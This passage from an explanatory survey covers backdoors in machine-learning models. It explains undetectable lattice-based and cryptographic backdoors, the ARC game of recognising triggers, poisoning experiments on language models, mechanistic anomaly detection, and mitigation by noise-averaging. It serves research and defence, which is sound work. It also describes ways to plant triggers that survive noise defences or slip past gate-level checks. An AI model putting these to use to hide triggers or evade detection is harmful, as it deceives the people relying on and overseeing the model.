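The test raises an alarm when the squared norm is below mn − m/2, halfway between the two averages. For a small shift, the test's advantage is about 0.28√(m/n).

Bogdanov and colleagues do not work this out for the network in their demonstration, but it can be calculated from the size of the first layer, which has 256 rows and 784 columns. The average squared norm is 200,704 for an honest matrix and about 200,448 for a planted one. The standard deviation is about 634, so the two averages are about 0.40 standard deviations apart. A test that flags matrices with a squared norm below 200,576 would flag about 42% of honest matrices and 58% of planted ones. Its advantage is about 0.16, so flagging a single network is only weak evidence of a backdoor. For the larger network with 10,000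 inputs and 100 rows, the advantage falls to about 0.03.

Both advantages are far from negligible, and the test takes a fraction of a second, so this backdoor is detectable under the 2022 definition even though the distributions are statistically close. The 2022 backdoor for ReLU networks has the same weakness. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) points out that a distinguisher's advantage against that backdoor tends to zero but is not cryptographically negligible.

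The norm test depends on the entries being normally distributed. Abbe, Li and Sly (2021), in *Proof of the Contiguity Conjecture and Lognormal Limit for the Symmetric Perceptron*, studied matrices whose entries are all −1 or 1. These all have the same norm, so the test is useless on them. Planting still favours matrices with many solutions, and when m/n stays fixed, the resulting distance does not tend to zero as the matrices grow. But no test becomes reliable, because any test whose false alarm rate tends to zero also catches a vanishing share of the planted matrices. For 256 rows and 784 columns, their limiting formula gives a distance of roughly 0.07. This suggests that the norm accounts for much of the gap in the normally distributed case.

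### Trying it on pictures of clothing

Bogdanov and colleagues trained an embedding network on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 greyscale pictures of clothing in ten categories. Each picture is 28 by 28 pixels, which gives the 784 inputs. A linear classifier using the network's output correctly categorized about 89% of the test pictures, compared with at most about 84% for purely linear models. A network can therefore satisfy all three constraints and still learn something useful, at least on an easy task.

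The backdoor was demonstrated by adding a scaled-up version of z to a picture of an ankle boot. The network placed the altered picture much closer to the original than it placed another picture of an ankle boot. Keeping the altered pixels within the permitted brightness range required first making all the pictures greyer, which reduced accuracy to about 86.5%.

Theorem 7 guarantees almost nothing for a network this small. With 784 inputs and 256 rows, 2<sup>n/m</sup> is only about 8, while √n is 28. If the missing constant is 1, the formula guarantees only a strength well below 1, even before the factor for depth. The backdoor could still be strong, but evidence for that has to come from experiments.

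Bogdanov and colleagues ran such experiments on single matrices with 100 columns. They planted a vector and looked for other vectors, with entries −1, 0 or 1, that came close to it. One method picked the shortest column of the matrix. The other two came from the 2025 paper. The online algorithm goes through the columns one at a time and chooses each entry to keep the running total small. Kernel rounding starts from an exact solution of Av = 0 and rounds it. The table gives the size of Az for the best vector z from each method, and smaller numbers mean stronger collisions.

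| Rows | Planted vector | Shortest column | Online algorithm | Kernel rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 × 10<sup>−10</sup> | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10<sup>−10</sup> | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 3.3 × 10<sup>−10</sup> | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

The planted vector beat the best alternative by a factor of roughly 200 to 400 million. Bogdanov and colleagues give the strength as about a billion.

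They also tried LLL, a standard algorithm for finding short vectors in lattices, on matrices with up to 50 columns. LLL can recover the planted vector when κ is extremely small, because the vector then stands out clearly from the alternatives. With 10 columns for every 3 rows, it failed whenever κ was at least 10<sup>−m/3</sup>. Beyond 50 columns, they expect rounding errors to make it fail for any κ. Software can calculate with more digits, so this obstacle is weaker than a proof of hardness.

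### Very strong backdoors lose the statistical guarantee

The planted and honest distributions are not statistically close in these experiments, which reached billionfold strength with a κ of about 10<sup>−9</sup>. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that the distributions stop being close when κ is very small. This happens because honest matrices then no longer contain any suitable vectors. With 100 columns, they typically contain such vectors only for κ above about 0.001 if there are 10 rows, and above about 0.12 if there are 30.

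The same limit applies to the clothing network. For a 256 by 784 matrix, suitable vectors typically exist only if κ is at least about 0.15. At κ = 0.1, an honest matrix has on average about 2<sup>−150</sup> such vectors. Someone with unlimited time could then identify a planted matrix almost without error by checking whether it has one. Bogdanov and colleagues say they can make the distance between colliding pictures orders of magnitude smaller than usual, depending on the parameters. At this matrix size, a collision that strong requires a κ outside the range where the planted and honest distributions are close.

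They think it plausible that very strong backdoors remain undetectable in practice because every test that exposes them takes too long to run. That would be computational undetectability, as in the earlier constructions, but they have not proved it. They ran a standard test of whether the entries in each row of a planted matrix follow a bell curve. It found nothing unusual, but it is not designed to find a hidden direction.

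### Using the key to prove who trained a network

A trainer could also use the same construction as a mark of origin. The trainer plants z, publishes the network and later reveals z to support a claim to have trained it. Anyone can check the claim by running the network on z and on the all-zero input and seeing whether the outputs are unusually close. Under the lattice assumption, nobody else can produce a vector that passes this test, even with access to all the weights.

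The basic version works only once, because anyone who sees z can copy it. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which let the trainer demonstrate knowledge of z without revealing it. But the proof identifies whoever made the first layer, who may not have trained the rest of the network. Another developer could keep that layer and retrain all the others within the same constraints, and z would still pass the check.

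### Honest networks have these triggers too

When the planted distribution is close to the honest one, almost every honest network must also contain colliding pairs of the planted kind. For example, if a matrix has 100 rows and 10,000 columns, and κ is twice the smallest value at which suitable vectors exist, an honest matrix has about 2<sup>100</sup> such vectors on average, among 2<sup>10,000</sup> candidates. Honest trainers do not know any of these vectors and have no feasible way to find one.

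If honest and dishonest training happen to produce the same matrix, the two networks can have identical weights and exactly the same triggers, but the dishonest trainer knows one of those triggers. No one can tell from the matrix which vector the dishonest trainer chose as the key, because all the suitable vectors are equally likely. In the random Fourier feature construction, by contrast, the planted weights contain a pattern that honest weights almost never have.

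The lattice assumption therefore has a different role than in the earlier white-box constructions, where a fast algorithm for the underlying problem would expose the backdoor. Here, such an algorithm would leave the distributions just as close, but it would let everyone find collisions in both honest and planted networks, so the key holder would lose the advantage. Even an exhaustive search for triggers would not reveal whether a network was planted, because both kinds contain them.

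## Can a defender recognise a trigger when it arrives?

A bank that cannot tell whether its classifier has a backdoor can still check whether each incoming application is a trigger, and pass any that probably are to a human clerk. Christiano and colleagues studied this problem as a game between an attacker and a defender.

Seeing the input before choosing a defence can help a defender. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, prove this for the related problem of adversarial inputs. Under cryptographic assumptions, they construct a task on which a defender who does extra computation after seeing the input beats every defender who has to publish a fixed model beforehand.

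### The game

The game involves a class F of functions that label every input 0 or 1, such as all networks with a certain layout, and a small number ε. It has four moves:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. Chance draws the trigger x\* from D.
3. The attacker sees x\* and chooses a backdoored function f\* from F. This function must give x\* a different label from f, but it may disagree with f on at most a fraction ε of the inputs drawn from D.
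4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input or f\* with x\*. The defender must either accept the input or raise an alarm.

The defender sees a complete description of the function, including any weights, and can draw more inputs from D and label them with that function. The attacker knows the defender's method from the start. If the coin selects an f\* that breaks the rules, the defender wins regardless of its answer.

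F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if a single method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, compared with the probability of 1/2 achieved by guessing.

The reference model in this game is f, a single function that the attacker chose. The definition doesn't involve honest training, so f may be inaccurate or have backdoors of its own. The defender only has to notice that the label for this input differs from the one f would have given. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a plain-language account from the Alignment Research Center, where the researchers did this work, calls letting the attacker choose f a worst-case assumption. The game allows this because a defender may know little about f.

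The trigger also differs from Snoogle's altered applications, which almost never occur in D. In this game, x\* comes from the usual stream of applications, and the attacker has to make the classifier change its answer on it. A method that wins the game is therefore not guaranteed to catch a "cleaned" application.

### Why chance has to choose the trigger

If the attacker could choose the trigger, the game would be too easy for the attacker. They could take two functions that agree on almost every input and choose a trigger on which they disagree. Either function could be the original, so the defender would have no way to tell which one was.

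The trigger must be drawn at random, and the attacker must also commit to f before seeing it. Christiano and colleagues show this with an example they call existing backdoor removal. Suppose the inputs are the roughly one million strings of 20 bits, all equally likely. For each input a, the class F contains the function that labels a as 1 and every other input as 0.

If the attacker instead sees x\* before choosing f, it can pick the f that singles out x\* and an f\* that singles out some other random input. The original function then behaves oddly at x\*, and the "backdoored" one has had that behaviour removed. The two functions disagree on only two inputs in a million.

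In both cases the defender receives a function that singles out one random input, along with an unrelated random input. Any such pair is equally likely in either case, so even with unlimited time, no method can do better than guessing whether a backdoor was planted or removed.

The real rules prevent this. The attacker first commits to an f that labels only one input, a, as 1. The trigger x\* is then drawn at random and is almost certainly a different input, so f labels it 0. The backdoored function must label x\* as 1, and the only function in F that does so labels every other input 0. The defender can therefore raise an alarm whenever the label is 1. This catches the trigger unless x\* equals a, and it gives a false alarm on about one in a million ordinary inputs.

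### How much freedom the attacker has

The defender's chance of recognising a trigger depends on how varied the functions in F are. If F contains every possible table of labels, the defender can't detect a change to one entry, because the other entries carry no information about it. But if F contains only rules of the form "approve anyone who earns at least t", an attacker can't change one applicant's label without also changing the labels of everyone whose income lies between that applicant's and the threshold.

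The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures this variety. F shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling them, some function in F gives those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that F shatters.

The income rules have a VC dimension of 1. They can label any single applicant either way, but no income rule approves someone who earns 30,000 and refuses someone who earns 50,000. The functions that single out one input also have a VC dimension of 1, because none of them gives the label 1 to more than one input. According to the Alignment Research Center, a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of adjustable weights.

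Write d for the VC dimension. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best confidence a defender with unlimited time can reach is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε))

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". Their proof puts the best confidence between 1 − 15dε and 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, as long as these are above one half. The defender's confidence therefore approaches 1 exactly when ε shrinks faster than 1/d.

The upper limit comes from an attack on a shattered set of d inputs. The attacker chooses a D that gives d − 1 of these inputs probability ε each and the last one the remaining probability. The attacker then labels the d − 1 inputs at random and, if x\* is one of them, flips only that label. Random labels are still random after one is flipped, so the defender can only guess. The probability that x\* is one of the d − 1 inputs is (d − 1)ε, and in that case the guess is wrong half the time.

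### Learning the function again and taking a vote

To reach the lower figure, the defender tries to work out how the original function would label the input. The bank would draw some ordinary applications, label them with Snoogle's classifier and train a new classifier on the results. If the new classifier labels the application in question differently from Snoogle's, the bank has reason to be suspicious.

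This works because f and f\* rarely disagree. A small sample will probably miss every input on which they differ, so its labels will match f's even if the defender has f\*. The new classifier then approximates f. Because x\* was drawn at random from D, the new classifier is as likely to be right about x\* as about any other input from D. An attacker who could choose x\* might pick one that the new classifier was likely to get wrong.

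A larger sample makes the prediction more accurate, but it is also more likely to include an input on which f and f\* disagree. The defender therefore uses many small samples and takes a majority vote.

The proof uses a prediction method that Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth published in 1994. From m − 1 labelled examples, it predicts the label of a new random input with an error rate of at most d/m. The argument then runs as follows:

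1. The defender sets m just above 1/(5ε). The chance that a sample contains an input on which f and f\* disagree is then at most (m − 1)ε, which is no more than one fifth.
2. The defender makes r predictions from r separate samples and raises an alarm if more than half of them differ from the label that the received function gives.
3. Suppose the defender has f. On average, at most a share d/m of the predictions are wrong, so the chance that half or more are wrong is at most 2d/m.
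4. Suppose the defender has f\*. For the vote to fail, either a quarter of the samples must contain a disagreement, or a quarter of the predictions must be wrong for other reasons. The first has a probability of at most e<sup>−r/200</sup>, which extra votes make as small as the defender likes. The second has a probability of at most 4d/m.
5. The coin is fair, so the overall error is about the average of 2d/m and 4d/m. This is 3d/m, which is less than 15dε.

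Extra votes cannot remove the remaining error, because all the predictions are for the same input. If that input is hard to predict, most of the samples may lead to the same mistake.

For example, let d = 100 and ε = 0.00001, so the backdoored function differs from the original on at most one input in 100,000. Each vote then uses about 1/(5ε) = 20,000 labelled inputs. Up to 20% of the samples contain an input on which the two functions disagree, and each prediction made from clean labels is wrong with probability at most 0.5%. The defender raises a false alarm at most 1% of the time and misses a trigger at most about 2% of the time, so the average error is at most about 1.5%. With r = 2,000 votes, e<sup>−r/200</sup> is only 0.005%, but the defender has to label 40 million inputs to judge a single input. Against the best attacker, no method can bring the average error below about 0.05%.

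The fair coin makes these figures look better than they would in a bank, where almost every application is genuine. With 10,000 genuine applications a day, a 1% false alarm rate would send 100 of them to the clerk.

The guarantee is also weak for neural networks. If a network with a million weights has a VC dimension of a million, the guarantee is better than guessing only when ε is below about 1 in 30 million. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that VC-dimension bounds are notoriously loose for neural networks. It adds that networks often learn from fewer examples than the theory requires, and that this defence would benefit too because it works by learning.

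### A defence that does not retrain

Christiano and colleagues also describe a defence that involves no new training. The defender draws a random function h from F, favouring functions that are close to the one received, and raises an alarm if h gives the input a different label. If P is any starting distribution over F and f′ is the function received, the chance of drawing h is proportional to

P(h) · e<sup>−m|h − f′|</sup>

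where |h − f′| is the share of inputs from D on which h and f′ disagree. Physicists call this form a Boltzmann distribution. A larger m keeps h closer to f′.

Since f and f\* differ on at most a share ε of inputs, swapping one for the other changes the probability of drawing any particular h by a factor of at most e<sup>2mε</sup>. With m = 20,000 and ε = 0.00001, this factor is about 1.5. A draw around f\* therefore predicts f nearly as well as a draw around f does. With a suitable P, the error is at most of the order of dε log(1/(dε)), which is worse than the voting method's error only by the logarithmic factor. The defender can also estimate how accurate the draws are for the function they received, instead of relying on the worst-case bound.

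### Defending in a reasonable amount of time

The method of Haussler and colleagues takes exponential time, so the theorem above doesn't provide a practical defence. Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if some polynomial-time method reaches any desired confidence whenever ε is below 1/p, where p is a fixed polynomial in the input length n and in 1/δ.

Any class that is efficiently learnable in the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) sense is also efficiently defendable. A class is learnable in this sense if a polynomial-time algorithm can, with high probability, learn a close approximation of any function in the class from labelled examples, whatever the distribution of inputs. The defender replaces the slow prediction method with this algorithm and takes the vote as before.

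Computing time is a bigger obstacle than the number of examples. The survey *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) explains that a polynomial number of examples is enough to learn any polynomial-size Boolean circuit, but the algorithm that does so takes exponential time.

Some classes are efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable, so the converse is false. Christiano and colleagues prove this in the random oracle model, an idealised setting in which every program can consult the same enormous table of random bits. For each n-bit key K, their class has one function, which labels an input x with the bit stored under K followed by x. No efficient algorithm can learn these functions. But any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid f\* to choose, and the defender wins by accepting every input.

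The defender wins here only because the attacker has no move, so the paper also gives a version in which the attacker has one. In this version, each function may have one exceptional input, and its description stores that input's label separately. The attacker can make x\* the exception, but the defender can read the description and check whether the input is listed there. The class is still not efficiently learnable.

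The same argument works without an oracle if each function may contain a random table of exponential size, but then nobody could evaluate the functions efficiently. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that efficiently computable examples also exist if one-way functions exist.

### Why general circuits cannot be defended

Boolean circuits of polynomial size can express roughly what neural networks can. If one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscators exist, no polynomial-time defender can recognise backdoor triggers for these circuits noticeably better than by guessing.

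The proof uses a puncturable pseudorandom function, which is a function C<sub>K</sub> whose output bits look random to anyone without the key K. The key's owner can "puncture" the key at an input x\*. The punctured key gives the correct output on every other input, but the output at x\* still looks random to anyone who has only the punctured key.

The attacker makes all n-bit inputs equally likely and obfuscates C<sub>K</sub> to get the original function f. After seeing x\*, the attacker builds a second circuit that stores the opposite of the correct bit for x\* and uses the punctured key on every other input. Obfuscating this circuit gives f\*, which differs from f only on x\*, one of the 2ⁿ inputs.

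To show that the defender cannot tell the two cases apart, the proof turns one into the other by small changes that no efficient algorithm can notice. Cryptographers call this a hybrid argument:

1. **Replace the random input x with x\*.** The defender starts with f and x. Chance drew x\* from the same distribution, and the attacker chose f without knowing it, so the probabilities are exactly the same.
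2. **Replace f with an intermediate circuit.** This circuit uses the punctured key on all other inputs and stores the correct bit for x\*. It computes the same function as f, so once both circuits are the same size, obfuscation hides the difference.
3. **Flip the stored bit.** The result is f\*. A defender who noticed this change could tell the correct bit from its opposite using only x\* and the punctured key. But the correct bit looks like a coin toss, and the opposite of a coin toss is also a coin toss.

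A defender with unlimited time would win this game almost every time. Suppose each circuit takes a million bits to describe and has 100-bit inputs. The VC dimension is at most a million and ε is 2<sup>−100</sup>, so the voting method fails with a probability of about 1 in 10<sup>23</sup>. The defender has enough information to recognise the trigger but no efficient way to use it.

The original function has to be obfuscated too, as in the construction of Kalavasis and colleagues. The rules of this game allow this because the attacker chooses f.

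### Does the barrier remain if the attacker can only poison data?

The attacker in this proof writes the circuit directly, whereas most practical attacks poison the training data. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that poisoning attacks cannot benefit from obfuscation in the same way.

Kaneko assumes that the training program is public and that the rule deciding which inputs are triggers affects training only through the labels of the examples. If training plants the rule, the program has learned it from those labels, so a poisoner cannot plant a rule that is too hard to learn. Whatever rule the poisoner plants, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same program and get a model that recognises triggers about as well as the poisoner's model responds to them.

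Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Each input was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. To classify it, the rule multiplied each number by a secret weight and added the results. The input was a trigger if dividing the total by 1,024 left a remainder of at least 512. Only one secret position counted in the easy version, while all 16 weights were random in the hard version. The attacker trained a model to respond to triggers, and the defender trained the same base model to say whether an input was a trigger. The table gives the range of scores across the four models with 10,000 poisoned triggers, where guessing would score 0.5.

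| Secret rule | Attacker's accuracy on new inputs | Defender's accuracy on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One position | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 |
| Sixteen random weights | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |

In the hard version, the attacker's models scored 0.82 to 0.87 on their own training examples, so they had memorised the examples without learning the rule. The experiment shows that ordinary fine-tuning could not learn the rule, but another algorithm might, since a list of 16 numbers is too short for cryptographic security.

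Kaneko's defender has a representative set of inputs already labelled as triggers or non-triggers, a large advantage that the defender in the game lacks. If a backdoor has a single trigger, as in the circuit proof, a poisoner would need a training distribution in which that trigger came up often. Under Kaneko's rules, the defender draws labelled examples from the same distribution and so would be given the trigger, whereas a real bank may never have seen one.

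Kaneko acknowledges that getting these examples is a separate problem, and tests one way to get them. An existing search tool, Piccolo, proposed likely triggers, and the backdoored model's responses supplied the labels. The rule required k particular strings to appear together. When k was one or two, these labels worked as well as the true ones. When k was three to eight, the defender typically needed about three times as many examples. When k was ten, most runs did not reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples.

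The argument also does not apply to a trainer who edits the weights or tampers with the random numbers, as in the 2022 constructions.

### Recognising a trigger by the path it takes

Decision trees are one natural class of functions for which the defender does not need to learn anything. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time, branching on its value, until it reaches a leaf, which gives the label. Christiano and colleagues prove that if all inputs are equally likely, a defender can recognise triggers in decision trees of polynomial size just by counting how many checks the tree makes on an input.

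If the path to a leaf tests k different bits, a random input follows that path with probability 2<sup>−k</sup>. A random input is therefore unlikely to follow any particular long path, and the defender raises an alarm when the input follows one.

To see why this catches triggers, consider all the inputs that end at the same leaf as x\* in f and also at the same leaf as x\* in f\*. The two trees give every one of these inputs different labels, so together they can make up at most a share ε of all inputs. If x\* meets k questions in f and k\* questions in f\*, these inputs have to match x\* on at most k + k\* bits. They therefore make up at least 2<sup>−(k + k\*)</sup> of all inputs, which gives

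2<sup>−(k + k\*)</sup> ≤ ε

When ε is tiny, at least one of the two paths must be long. The path in f is probably short, because x\* was drawn at random after the attacker had fixed f, and few random inputs follow long paths in a tree with a limited number of leaves. The long path is therefore almost certainly the one in f\*.

For example, suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the defender wants an error of at most 1%. The defender raises an alarm if the input's path has a probability of 1 in 100,000 or less, which means the path checks 17 or more different bits. Even if all 1,000 leaves were that rare, a random input would reach one of them at most 1% of the time. The guarantee applies when ε is below 1 in 10 billion.

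This defence needs no labelled examples and takes about as long as running the tree once, whereas learning-based methods generally have to evaluate the tree many times. Christiano and colleagues know of no efficient algorithm that learns these trees from uniformly random examples alone, though one exists for learners who can choose their own inputs. The proof assumes uniformly random inputs, which loan applications are not. The researchers suspect that similar methods would work for other functions that are constant over large regions, and perhaps for other input distributions.

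### Mechanistic defences

Christiano and colleagues call a defence mechanistic if it examines how the function computes its answer for the given input, for example by counting the questions in a decision tree.

A defender could extend this idea by looking for rare events inside the computation. When a Boolean formula processes the suspicious input, the defender could record which bits arrive at each gate and raise an alarm if any of these patterns would be very unlikely for a random input.

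Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this check. The original function is x<sub>n</sub> AND x<sub>n−1</sub>, the last two bits of the input. For inputs of four bits, the backdoored version is

f\* = (((x₁ OR (x₄ AND x₂)) AND x₂) OR (x₄ AND x₃)) AND x₃

Multiplying out the brackets gives a simpler formula for the same function:

f\* = (x₁ AND x₂ AND x₃) OR (x₄ AND x₃)

This differs from the original, x₄ AND x₃, only on the input 1110. In the simpler formula, the backdoor is easy to see because the part "x₁ AND x₂ AND x₃" is rarely true. With 30 bits, the corresponding part would be true for only about one input in 500 million. But in Read's version, every gate receives every possible pattern of bits at least one time in eight, regardless of the input's length. The trigger is a rare combination of individually common events, so checking each gate separately does not reveal it.

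Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defender might first rewrite the formula in a form that exposes the rare part. They give no general method for doing this, and they leave open whether Boolean formulas of polynomial size are efficiently defendable. These formulas are equivalent to circuits whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input length. They are not efficiently learnable if it is hard to compute cube roots modulo a large number whose prime factors are secret. A defence that worked on all of them would therefore need something other than learning, and it would make them the first natural example of a class that is efficiently defendable but known, under a standard assumption, not to be efficiently learnable.

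Mechanistic defences for neural networks are still experimental. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested detectors on language models deliberately trained to behave oddly in some contexts. Some detectors did well on certain tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues think such detectors may be useful when little is at stake, but that high-stakes uses will probably require better detectors and better ways to evaluate them.

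The Alignment Research Center has kept working on the underlying theory. A decision tree's structure directly gives the probability of each path, so the defender need not estimate it by running the tree on random inputs. The talk *Low probability estimation* describes a conjecture that would extend this advantage much further: if random sampling can estimate a quantity, an algorithm that uses the structure of the computation can estimate it at least as well. The researchers have been studying the conjecture on simple networks with random weights.

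Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026, aiming to find mechanistic explanations of trained networks and use them to detect unwanted behaviour. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano estimates about a 10% chance of achieving the most ambitious version of this goal before AI systems surpass human researchers and make the work obsolete. The plan requires that explanations of a network's behaviour are not much harder to find than the behaviour itself, which Christiano considers less likely than not.

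## Can a backdoor be neutralised without finding it?

A bank that cannot tell whether its classifier has a backdoor can still change how it uses the classifier. Even if a backdoor is undetectable, its trigger may stop working when the bank adds noise to the inputs or combines the network's answers to several different inputs. Correcting a model or its outputs without first deciding whether the model has a backdoor is called mitigation. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues compare mitigation to washing your hands, which removes germs you cannot see and does no harm if there are none.

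### Averaging over noisy copies of an input

In their 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues propose a simple defence. The bank makes many copies of an application x, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and averages the outputs. Let f be the delivered network, with outputs between −1 and 1, and let t be a list of d independent normal numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The averaged output is

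A(x) = average of f(x + t) over the noise t

If two inputs are close together compared with σ, their noisy copies cover almost the same region, so their averages are almost equal. Theorem 7.1 makes this precise:

|A(x) − A(x′)| ≤ (e√2 / σ) · ‖x − x′‖

The constant e√2 is about 3.84. If σ is 40 times the length of the trigger, the trigger can move the average by less than 0.1, so it cannot reverse a decision whose averaged score is 0.5. This holds for every network f, including one designed by a dishonest trainer, and requires no assumption about the data. The bank can only estimate the average, but about 1,060 noisy copies give an estimate within 0.1 of it 99% of the time, whatever the length of the input.

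Keeping the averaged classifier accurate does require an assumption. Let T be the true function, which gives the correct output for each input. Suppose T changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the inputs are spread evenly over some region. Then

average error of A ≤ average error of f + 2Lσ√d

If T changes abruptly, averaging blurs the change and causes mistakes. The limit on small triggers holds even if a bank does not know L, so the bank can still try the defence and measure its accuracy on labelled applications.

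The guarantee is weak for inputs of ordinary size. In the paper's example, f has an average error of ε, L is d<sup>−3/4</sup> and σ is εd<sup>1/4</sup>. The averaged classifier then has an error of at most 3ε, and an attacker has to flip a number of bits proportional to √d to change its output much. If ε is 0.1, the stated bound rules out a change of more than ¼ from a single flipped bit only when d is at least about 560 million. A tighter calculation lowers that threshold to about a million.

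For classifiers that return labels, the bank can take the most common label among the noisy copies. Vafa's lecture *Backdoors in ML* (2026) presents a 2019 theorem by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter about this vote. If a share p of the noisy copies get the winning label, no change to the input shorter than σΦ<sup>−1</sup>(p) can alter the result, where Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the normal distribution function. This distance is about σ for p = 0.84 and about 2.3σ for p = 0.99. This kind of guarantee holds even if the network has an undetectable backdoor, because it applies to the vote and not to the delivered network.

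### Triggers that survive the noise

A trainer who can guess the bank's choice of σ can plant a backdoor with a larger trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues note that the signature backdoor can be adapted in this way. An error-correcting code adds enough redundancy to the signature for the hidden verifier to read it despite the noise. The noisy copies of a triggered application then still activate the backdoor, so averaging the model's outputs on them does not remove its effect.

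The bank cannot always neutralise a backdoor by adding more noise. In the random Fourier feature backdoor, adding the key reverses the sign of every feature, including on noisy copies, so the averaged score changes sign however large σ is. The theorem still holds because averaging also shrinks the scores towards zero. With 10,000 input numbers, noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01 multiplies each averaged feature by about three billionths. The classifier would become useless on clean applications long before the noise was as large as the trigger.

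Averaging also fails if Snoogle wants to harm one particular customer. Snoogle can corrupt the network's answers throughout a small region around that customer's application, so that nearly all the noisy copies of it get the wrong answer too. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out that this need not noticeably reduce the network's overall accuracy.

Within its limits, the defence applies equally to planted and natural triggers, because the theorem depends only on the size of the change. It gives little protection against the stickers and image patches described earlier, which change a few pixels by a large amount. It also does not apply directly to words added to a text.

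### Asking about random inputs instead

The 2024 defences of Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues query the network at inputs that are usually far from the one the attacker chose. They build on a method from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs. Vafa illustrates it with a calculator that gives wrong answers to a few sums. To compute 595 + 1,431 safely, the user picks a random number r, uses the calculator to find 595 + r and 1,431 − r, and adds the two results. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common answer. This works even if the calculator's maker sabotaged 595 + 1,431, because sabotaging most of the random sums would make the calculator obviously unreliable.

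A mitigator applies the same idea to a network. It may submit inputs of its choice to the network and draw labelled examples from the true data distribution D, but it does not need the weights. There are two kinds:

- A **global mitigator** returns a complete cleaned model.
- A **local mitigator** receives one input x\* and returns only the answer for that input.

Either kind must be much cheaper than training a new model, since otherwise the bank could simply ignore Snoogle's network.

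The security definition replaces the honestly trained model with what the paper calls a canonical distribution of clean models. The defender chooses this distribution, which may depend on D but not on the delivered network. A mitigator is secure if, for every sufficiently accurate network f, the mitigator's output is accurate and has almost the same distribution as a model drawn from the canonical distribution. Many networks may be accurate enough to pass the bank's tests, and a dishonest trainer picks one of them for its hidden behaviour. With a secure mitigator, the bank's final model has almost the same distribution whichever of these networks the trainer picks.

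The canonical distribution could be the output of an honest training procedure, but it doesn't have to be. The strongest version of the definition requires the total variation distance between the two distributions to be negligible. A weaker version, for numerical outputs, requires the answer for every x\* to be within δ of the canonical answer, except with negligible probability.

### Functions with a few large weights

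The global mitigator works on inputs made of n bits, each written as −1 or 1. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of products of the bits, and the weights are called Fourier coefficients. For example, the majority vote of three bits is

½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃

A function is τ-heavy if every nonzero weight has size at least τ, so this one is ½-heavy. The mitigator assumes that all inputs are equally likely and that the true labels are close to those of some τ-heavy function. It then has two steps:

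1. Query the delivered network with the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which finds the products with large weights without trying all 2ⁿ of them.
2. Discard the network's weights for these products and estimate new ones from fresh labelled examples.

The new weights come from data Snoogle does not control, so it can influence the result only through the list of products found in the first step. For majority voting, the theorem requires the network to be wrong on at most one input in 576. Corrupting so few inputs changes each weight by at most 1/6, so the four real products keep weights of at least 1/3 and all others have weights of at most 1/6. The algorithm therefore returns the same four products for every network that is accurate enough.

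This can take far less computation than learning from random examples. Decision trees that ask at most log₂ n questions are 2/n-heavy, so the mitigator handles them in polynomial time. The standard method for learning them from random examples takes about n<sup>log n</sup> steps, or roughly 10<sup>30</sup> for n = 1,000, and researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time method exists. But the theorem requires the delivered network to be almost perfect. For n = 1,000, it can be wrong on only one input in 36 million, and the bank would need tens of millions of labelled examples to check this.

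### An almost-linear function, worked through

Suppose the bank wants a credit limit, in thousands, based on two ratings a and b between 0 and 12. The true limit is close to 1 + 2a + 3b. A customer with ratings (1, 2) should get a limit of 9, but Snoogle has altered the network to return 50.

The local mitigator never asks the network about (1, 2). It draws a random point from the square of possible ratings and a second point on the same ray from (1, 2). It then extends the straight line through the network's two answers back to (1, 2), repeats the process and takes the median. Here are three rounds:

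| First point | Network's answer | Second point | Network's answer | Implied limit at (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 6) | 27 | (7, 10) | 45 | 9 |
| (5, 2) | 17 | (9, 2) | 5 | 29 |
| (1, 4) | 15.1 | (1, 8) | 26.9 | 9.2 |

In the first round, (7, 10) is twice as far from the customer as (4, 6), so the implied limit is 27 − (45 − 27) = 9. The second round happens to use another input that Snoogle altered, where the right answer was 25. The median of the three results is 9.2, so neither the 29 nor the original 50 corrupts the final answer.

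The mitigator must choose the second point so that each point, considered separately, is uniformly distributed over all possible inputs and is therefore unlikely to be one that Snoogle has altered. Picking the second point evenly along the ray would put it near the customer's input too often. In an n-dimensional ball, only 2<sup>−n</sup> of the volume is within half a radius of the centre, but an even choice along a ray from the centre would land there half the time. Snoogle could then corrupt that tiny region without affecting accuracy. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove a sampling lemma that gives the right distribution for any bounded convex set of inputs.

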